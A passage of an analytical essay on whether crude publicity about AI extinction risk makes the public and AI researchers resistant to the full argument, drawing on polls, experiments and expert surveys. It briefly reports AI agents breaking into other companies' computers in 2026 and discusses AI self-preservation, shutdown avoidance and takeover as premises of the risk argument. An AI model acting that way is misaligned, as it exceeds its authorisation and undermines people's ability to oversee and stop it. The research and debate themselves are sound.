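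On average, people's estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimates more than articles did. The publicity tested was as crude as any that people worry about, but it did not backfire on average.

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven more items. Average estimates and concern rose after every item. The largest rise, 11 points, followed Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which called for shutting down AI development. The smallest, about 4 points each, followed a second TIME article and one from Fox News. The results show no sign that Yudkowsky's drastic demand made people resist his message. But only 50 people saw each item. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between any two items would have a margin of error of about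 8 points, so even the gap between the largest and smallest rises could be due to chance.

Trust in the source seemed to matter. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items, which increased concern the least. An effect of trust would be consistent with the chatbot experiments, where discrediting the speaker weakened the argument. But the items differed in many other ways, and the Fox News video raised people's estimates of extinction risk about as much as The Economist did.

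None of these tests had a control group. Participants answered the same question about extinction before and after watching a video about AI causing extinction, so many could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. One measure couldn't detect backfire because it counted people whose estimates fell as showing no effect, but the average estimates don't have that problem. Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys, and a commenter noted that its members are unusually liberal and well educated.

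The Observatory has also asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI, so it measures how many people think of AI unprompted. Otto reports the share who did:

| Survey | Named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| Most recent | 24% |

With about 300 people per survey, the rise from 12% to 15% could be due to chance, unlike the rise from 7% to 24%. Otto calls the method rough, partly because some participants don't take the questions seriously. It also counts anyone who writes "robots" or "computers" as aware of AI existential risk, which would include a person whose only exposure to the idea was The Terminator.

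The share kept rising after the publicity of 2023, which one might not expect if the publicity had taught people to dismiss the idea. But AI also improved enormously over the same period, and that could have raised awareness even without the publicity.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Far more people say they are worried when a question mentions AI. In Quinnipiac University's national poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned.

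Politico commissioned a survey of 2,064 American adults in the middle of the same month. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The website Common Dreams reported the total under the title *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But people who call the risk moderate aren't necessarily afraid of it. Some readers might call Carlsmith's 10% moderate, for example. Without the people who answered "moderate", the total is 37%.

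People worry even more about what other people will do with AI. Asked to choose, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a survey of 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

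Support for slowing or stopping AI development depends heavily on the options a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News reported that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the United States needed it to compete and hoped it would lead to medical discoveries. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

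These numbers rule out the extreme possibility that a decade of publicity about killer robots has left most Americans unable to take the danger seriously. Publicity could still have made people somewhat less receptive to the full arguments, or done more harm than good overall. A better introduction to the subject might have made 80% of Americans concerned instead of 73%, or given the same people better reasons for concern.

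The polls also can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of events, because they came after AI agents had broken into other companies' computers and employees of AI companies had publicly asked for a slowdown. Some opinions still barely changed. Quinnipiac found that 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of that size.

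A longer comparison shows a clearer change, but only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives may have become resistant or may be following their party, and the poll results don't distinguish between these explanations. But CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow partisanship, so the size of the divide may depend on the question asked.

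In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, so researchers who test a message about AI risk now will struggle to find people who haven't heard something like it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans hold that view. It includes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who responded to an October poll. His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *Terminator*, in which, as he put it, the robots came back and killed everybody. He mentioned the film seriously. He thought people could relate to it, and he didn't know how things would turn out. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", he said.

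Although one truck driver's answer can't show how people in general react, it does show that the caricature doesn't have to make someone dismissive. He had the film in mind and still took the danger seriously, but he didn't know what to do about it.

### Belief and action

Trippenbach and colleagues address this gap between worry and action in a 2025 paper from the Seismic Foundation, an organisation that wants the public to demand rules for AI. They argue that messages about extinction don't mobilise people, and give three reasons. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death, and minimise or reject messages that remind them of it. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so they find stories about AI rapidly improving itself unrealistic. The third is that people engage more with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through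 an AI takeover.

They also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose which would be most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a politician. Jobs ranked first, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or near last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

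This method ranks messages against one another, so one message must come last whatever its effect. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 10 people in 100 to sign a petition, one about children 9, and one about extinction 6. The extinction message would rank last even though it gained signatures, and it would also rank last if it gained none or put people off signing. The ranking therefore can't show whether a message backfired. Because it measures which message people prefer, it also doesn't show whether any of the messages changed anyone's beliefs.

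This result is consistent with the experiments in which messages about extinction made people more worried. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised people's ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and someone's rating could easily rise that much without their ever writing to a politician. The ranking gives an advocate who wants signatures and has room for only one message a reason to choose jobs, but a message about jobs won't teach people that AI could cause human extinction.

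Trippenbach and colleagues also had polling and search data from three years of headlines. The share of people concerned about loss of control had stayed at about 60%, and internet searches for "AI extinction" had remained extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a teenager who had been confiding in a chatbot.

The events of 2026 complicate this. By September, most Americans had followed the news of a proposed slowdown, and more people favoured a pause than opposed one in Politico's poll, so it had clearly become possible to get the public's attention. But the warnings that year came with accounts of real break-ins by AI agents, which gave people something concrete to think about. Trippenbach and colleagues had said the extinction message lacked this. Support for a pause in a poll also doesn't show that people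 had mobilised.

The theory about death predicts that people who defend themselves against reminders of death will stop reading about AI risk. In Johanna's study, people who had read the frightening article were slightly keener to read more. That counts a little against the theory, at least as it applies to one article. A firmer conclusion would require counting how many people actually read more.

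If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, idea inoculation may be the wrong thing for advocates to worry about. People like Theusch don't need their resistance to the argument undone. Leading with jobs would also avoid one cause of inoculation, since people who have only heard about AI taking jobs have no caricature of the extinction argument to confuse with the real one.

### The experiment proposed in 2021

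None of these studies gave people publicity first and a full argument later. In 2021, a participant in a discussion group on building the effective altruism movement proposed an experiment that would do this. The proposal was mainly about the movement's general ideas, such as that some charities do far more good than others, but the design would work for any cause, including AI risk.

Student volunteers would first say how far they agreed with the ideas. The researchers would then randomly assign them to hear a highly rated speaker on the subject, a poorly rated one, or a speaker on something unrelated. Two weeks later, they would split each group in three and repeat the process, making nine groups. After each talk, the students would say how convinced they were. The researchers might also give them some money and see whether they donated it.

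Comparing students who heard the poor speaker with those who heard the unrelated one would show whether a bad talk backfires. Comparing students who heard the poor speaker and then the good one with those who heard only the good one would test for a net loss. Measuring attenuation requires all four groups, including the students who heard only unrelated talks. The two-week gap also matters, because an effect that disappears within two weeks can't make people much harder to persuade when they meet the argument years later.

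No one appears to have published this experiment, on either AI risk or effective altruism. The original proposal attracted no comments. A small team might hesitate to run it because the most interesting question requires the most participants and is therefore the most expensive to study.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

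2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the size of the difference in standard deviations. For attenuation, which depends on four averages instead of two, the 2 becomes a 4. Suppose the full argument alone moves people by 0.2 standard deviations, and earlier publicity halves that effect:

| What researchers want to detect | Size | Groups | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The argument's effect | 0.2 | 2 | 392 | 784 |
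| A net loss | 0.1 | 2 | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| Attenuation | 0.1 | 4 | 3,136 | about 12,500 |

If publicity removes half of an argument's effect, measuring that loss takes 16 times as many people as measuring the effect itself. The difference to detect is half as large, which multiplies the number by four, and the extra uncertainty and the extra groups each double it. If publicity removed only a quarter of the effect, the experiment would need about 50,000 people.

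Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment had 4,800 participants. If they had split the same number among the four groups, they could have reliably detected attenuation of about 0.16 standard deviations, but not 0.1. The 89 people at Harvard would have been far too few even if Kestin and Soares had randomly assigned what each of them read beforehand.

In the 2021 proposal, participants first say what they already think. If those answers had a correlation of 0.7 with their final answers, using them in the analysis would cut the number of participants needed roughly in half. Researchers could also reduce the cost by testing only for a net loss, not for attenuation. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a session that took 38 minutes on average. At that rate, payments for two sessions would total about $103,000 for a test of net loss, or $414,000 for a test of attenuation, before any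 savings from using the earlier answers.

Researchers would also have to recruit extra people to make up for those who don't return for the second session. If fewer people returned after a bad talk about AI risk than after an unrelated one, the groups would no longer be comparable, and the estimate of net loss would be less reliable. But the difference in return rates would be evidence about whether a bad talk makes people avoid the topic, if the researchers had told everyone beforehand what the second talk was about.

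## Researchers and other expert audiences

Publicity could make a few hundred AI researchers harder to persuade by the full argument without any national poll detecting the change. Researchers have more influence than most people because journalists quote them, governments consult them, and other people take their word for what AI can do. They are also far more likely than the general public to encounter the full argument eventually, which is why publicity reduced the number of specialists persuaded but increased the number of general readers persuaded in the earlier calculation with 500 specialists.

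A researcher may also react differently to a headline about killer robots. If she works on robots that still struggle to open doors, she knows how far off a robot army is. She may also feel that the newspaper is accusing her and her colleagues of endangering everybody. She has more reason than most readers to conclude that people who worry about AI risk don't know what they are talking about.

### The first reactions

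In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book arguing that AI could surpass human intelligence and escape human control. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking gave widely reported warnings the same year. Many researchers probably saw the headlines before reading the book, since headlines are much quicker to read, though this is a guess.

The best-known reply came in 2015 from Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher then at the Chinese company Baidu. He said there might be killer robots in the far future, but that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

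Ng was responding to both the coverage and the argument. The killer robots came from the headlines, but his comparison with Mars is an objection about timing. It also applies to Carlsmith's argument, whose first premise is that very capable AI will be possible by 2070. Someone who expects such AI to take centuries can understand the argument and still reject that premise. Ng could therefore have kept his objection about timing even after learning that the argument doesn't involve evil robots.

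The objection about timing persisted among experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that does science better than the best human scientists, and 42% of those who answered agreed that it was too far away to be worth worrying about.

Field also asked what people most often get wrong about catastrophic risk from AI. One participant described the caricature, in which AI becomes conscious and tries to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another disputed a premise, writing that the current approach won't lead to general AI at all. Field printed only a selection of the answers, so they don't show which kind is more common. To find out, somebody would have to sort a large number of objections by the premise each one is about. *Why They Disagree*,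 a working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, does something similar by dividing both sides' positions into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises.

### What researchers have heard and read

In February and March 2022, eight years after the warnings from Musk and Hawking, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the name for the problem at the centre of most full arguments.

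Gates presented participants with two of the main steps in the argument: that highly intelligent systems won't pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have a reason to avoid being shut down. Participants were split on both. Those who disagreed said, for example, that developers would solve these problems in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch them, or that nobody would design a system with such incentives. These are mostly objections to Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard it is to build safe systems, and someone who had never seen a film like The Terminator could raise all of them.

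Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures don't show which way their beliefs moved, and there was no comparison group. Some people may also have overstated the effect out of politeness to an interviewer who had got back in touch. Even so, the results don't fit the idea that years of crude coverage had closed researchers' minds, since many still spent an hour or so discussing the subject and said it had changed their thinking.

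Researchers' reactions also depend on what they read. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes a pilot study in which 28 randomly selected authors of machine learning papers rated introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical texts by other machine learning researchers to philosophical ones, and their favorite was an essay by one such researcher, Jacob Steinhardt. Carlsmith's report was among the unpopular texts, although one commenter doubted that many participants had spent the hour or more needed to read it. Participants' complaints included too much philosophy, speculation and emphasis on fear, and too little empirical evidence.

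If the woman's friend had given Carlsmith's paper to an AI researcher, it might have failed to persuade her even if she had never seen a headline about AI risk. Years of alarming coverage may have caused researchers' distaste for frightening texts, but scientists in most fields would probably ask for evidence anyway. The same commenter pointed out that the two most direct discussions of existential risk were among the least popular. Researchers may like a text because it claims less, in which case its popularity is little evidence that it would persuade them of the full argument.

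### Familiarity and concern

Field tested familiarity in more detail, by asking participants how well they knew eight terms. The table gives the share who had never heard of a term, or had heard of it and knew no more than that:

| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
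| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different objectives to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Markov random fields | A statistical model used in machine learning | 41% |

The third row is striking because Carlsmith's argument depends on instrumental convergence. The paper's abstract overstates the unfamiliarity by saying that only 21% had heard of the term, when 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. But people can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI.

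People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. People who knew instrumental convergence better were also somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, and that cartoonish public discussion, such as comparisons with the Terminator, may contribute to it.

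That is possible, but the survey didn't measure exposure to cartoonish coverage, and a small group of participants could have produced most of the correlation. About 9% of participants were AI safety researchers, who know their field's vocabulary. On a five-point scale, they rated the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks at 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If safety researchers also scored two points higher on familiarity, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the difference between them and everyone else would produce a correlation of about −0.19 even if knowing the term made no difference among the other participants. People who worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, so concern could cause familiarity.

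Field also tried to change people's minds by randomly assigning them to read one of four texts. These were an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; an older warning by Bill Joy about several technologies; and a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants found Russell's the most convincing. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no significant difference between the texts, and wondered whether people were being defensive.

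The test was too small to support that explanation. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, comparing final ratings would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on a five-point scale, which would be a very large effect for an excerpt that takes less than five minutes to read. The written objections weren't obviously defensive either. Some participants criticized the method of extrapolating trends from a graph, and one compared it to predicting from Moore's law that transistors will eventually become impossibly small.

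### Eighty hours of argument

If people doubt AI risk because they don't know the arguments, learning the arguments should make them more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested this twice.

The first test was a 2022 tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term predictions. Participants discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Scott Alexander objected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments and couldn't absorb them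 in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

The Institute then ran a more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It paired 11 sceptics, who were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the tournament, with 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Karnofsky and other material on AI existential risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and they tried to summarise each other's views. Experts from DeepMind and elsewhere also answered questions.

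| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

(The table leaves out one sceptic who changed an estimate only to correct a typing error.)

The median sceptic's estimate rose by as much as it would after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the ratio given to a weak argument about killer robots in the earlier worked example. The strong argument in that example had a ratio of 4 and would have raised an estimate of 0.10% to 0.40%. News that governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 did not move the sceptics, but three of the six people on the other side who became less worried gave it as a reason.

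The sceptics' estimates stayed low after they had spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the arguments. This counts against the view that people disagree about AI risk only because they haven't engaged with the arguments. At the end, the sceptics listed the best arguments for concern, including instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial incentives to be careless, and their list closely matched the concerned group's own. Their low estimates therefore didn't come from confusing the full argument with the plot of a film.

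Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence, which seems right. The project had only 22 participants, whom the Institute had chosen because they disagreed strongly. Some of them said that the other side still misunderstood them, and a deeper understanding may take longer than two months. The sceptics had also already taken part in the tournament, so any effect its arguments had on them came before the first estimate in the table. They could have moved little afterwards partly because they had already been persuaded as far as they were going to be.

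The question was also narrow. A catastrophe counted only if humanity went extinct or suffered a collapse lasting at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive might not count, although Carlsmith would call it an existential catastrophe. One concerned participant lowered an estimate for this reason, after coming to think that takeover was more likely relative to extinction. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Several sceptics said that even a 1% risk of extinction would be alarmingly high.

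The two groups' reasons came from their ideas about how the world works. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out. People seem unlikely to pick up either idea from a headline about robots. Even if crude publicity explains why the sceptics didn't change their minds, it doesn't explain why their arguments had so little effect on the concerned group. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants in the tournament looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which could happen in either group.

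Experts often finish adversarial collaborations without changing sides, even when the subject has never been in the news. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed one. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and for the other 41% or so the outcome was complicated. The sample didn't include scholars who gave up partway, who may have got on worst with their opponents.

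The sceptics did say what would change their minds. One of the most informative questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are closer to this kind of evidence than any essay, although they don't settle that question. Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this question was informative mainly because people expect peers they trust to have good reasons. If researchers generally rely on one another in this way, publicity could affect researchers who never saw it by influencing their colleagues.

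### Who stays to hear the whole argument

Advocates sometimes point out that the people who have studied AI risk longest are the most worried. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes the economist Philip Trammell's reply that people who find the first arguments unconvincing stop listening, so the later arguments reach only people the earlier ones persuaded.

Suppose 1,000 researchers start reading an argument with six steps, like Carlsmith's. At each step, 70% of those still reading are convinced and continue, and the rest stop. Only 168 reach the sixth step, and 118 of them accept it. A survey of those who read the whole argument would find that 70% believed its conclusion. If all 1,000 had read to the end, and each step had still convinced 70% of those who accepted the steps before it, only 12% would have accepted all six.

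The believers would have good reason to feel confident, because every sceptic they met would have rejected a step that most people accept. But this would happen whether the argument was right or wrong. In a survey like Field's, people more familiar with the subject would also be more concerned, even though choosing to study it had made nobody more worried than being made to read about it would have.

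The adversarial collaboration comes closest to testing this, because the Institute paid sceptics to keep engaging with the arguments when they might otherwise have stopped. They heard all the arguments and stayed sceptical, as Trammell's account predicts. But the Institute had picked them for their scepticism, so their response doesn't show how a typical researcher would respond. The tournament is better in that respect, since it didn't choose superforecasters for their views on AI, and they weren't persuaded either. None of the ten self-described experts at Harvard became more worried after the talk, but they had chosen to attend, so their responses are weak evidence.

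Selection also works in the other direction. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone may decide not to build it, so a survey of people who do build it would miss her. Kestin and Soares mention career choice as one reason AI researchers' estimates might be too low.

Trammell's account doesn't make arguments worthless. Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon on LessWrong, replied that he had held back for years because he could imagine a clever person talking him into a complicated but false argument. Reading the critics helped convince him, because so many seemed to miss the main points. A reader can learn something from the quality of the objections, even if she can't learn much from counting who believes what. Noosphere89 accepted this but thought the selection was usually strong enough to leave only limited evidence.

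Another comment there, quoted from a Twitter discussion, is that if the early stages of a case put critics off, fewer people will be left to find mistakes in the later stages. A crude headline could therefore harm the full argument by driving away sceptical researchers, and no survey of persuasion would measure that harm. Sympathetic readers would do most of the checking, and would take the shortage of good objections as a sign that none existed.

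### Expert surveys as publicity grew

If publicity hardens researchers on balance, one might expect their concern to have fallen after the open letters of 2023. It didn't. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016 about when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business site, reports the main results, and Kestin and Soares give the average from 2023:

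| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, median | 5% | 10% |
| The same, average | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled, but the average rose by only about two percentage points. The median exaggerates the change because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so it can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. Across the three versions of the question in the later survey, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%. If that share had been two or three points lower, the median of those answers would have been below 10%.

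Still, researchers' concern doesn't seem to have fallen, which counts against the strongest version of the claim. This doesn't show that publicity made them more worried, or even that it did no harm, because better AI could have raised their concern by more than bad publicity lowered it. In 2016, researchers expected machines to reach the level described in the table by 2061. In 2022 they expected it by 2059, and in 2023 by 2047. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters all came out between the last two surveys.

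The surveys also didn't follow the same people. The latest one invited researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, leaving 1,580 people after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. If, for example, three in ten of them were newcomers to the field who gave an average of 25%, the rest would have averaged 15.4%, slightly less than the average in 2023. Established researchers could therefore have become a little less worried while the field as a whole became more worried. People who answer a survey about the future of AI may also be more worried than those who don't. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

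Answers from December 2024 came too early to show how researchers reacted to the events of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow down development of the most advanced systems. Asked whether an AI system that could improve itself might be a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% thought it very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With so few people, each figure could easily be off by eight or nine points, and the questions differ too much from those AI Impacts asked for the poll to extend the trend.

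None of these surveys gave researchers a full argument and measured their response. A researcher whose estimate rose from 5% to 10% because of GPT-4 might still dismiss Carlsmith's paper because the subject reminds her of killer robots. AI Impacts could test this by giving the argument to a random half of its next sample and asking everyone what coverage they had already seen. As at Harvard, though, exposure to that coverage wouldn't be random.
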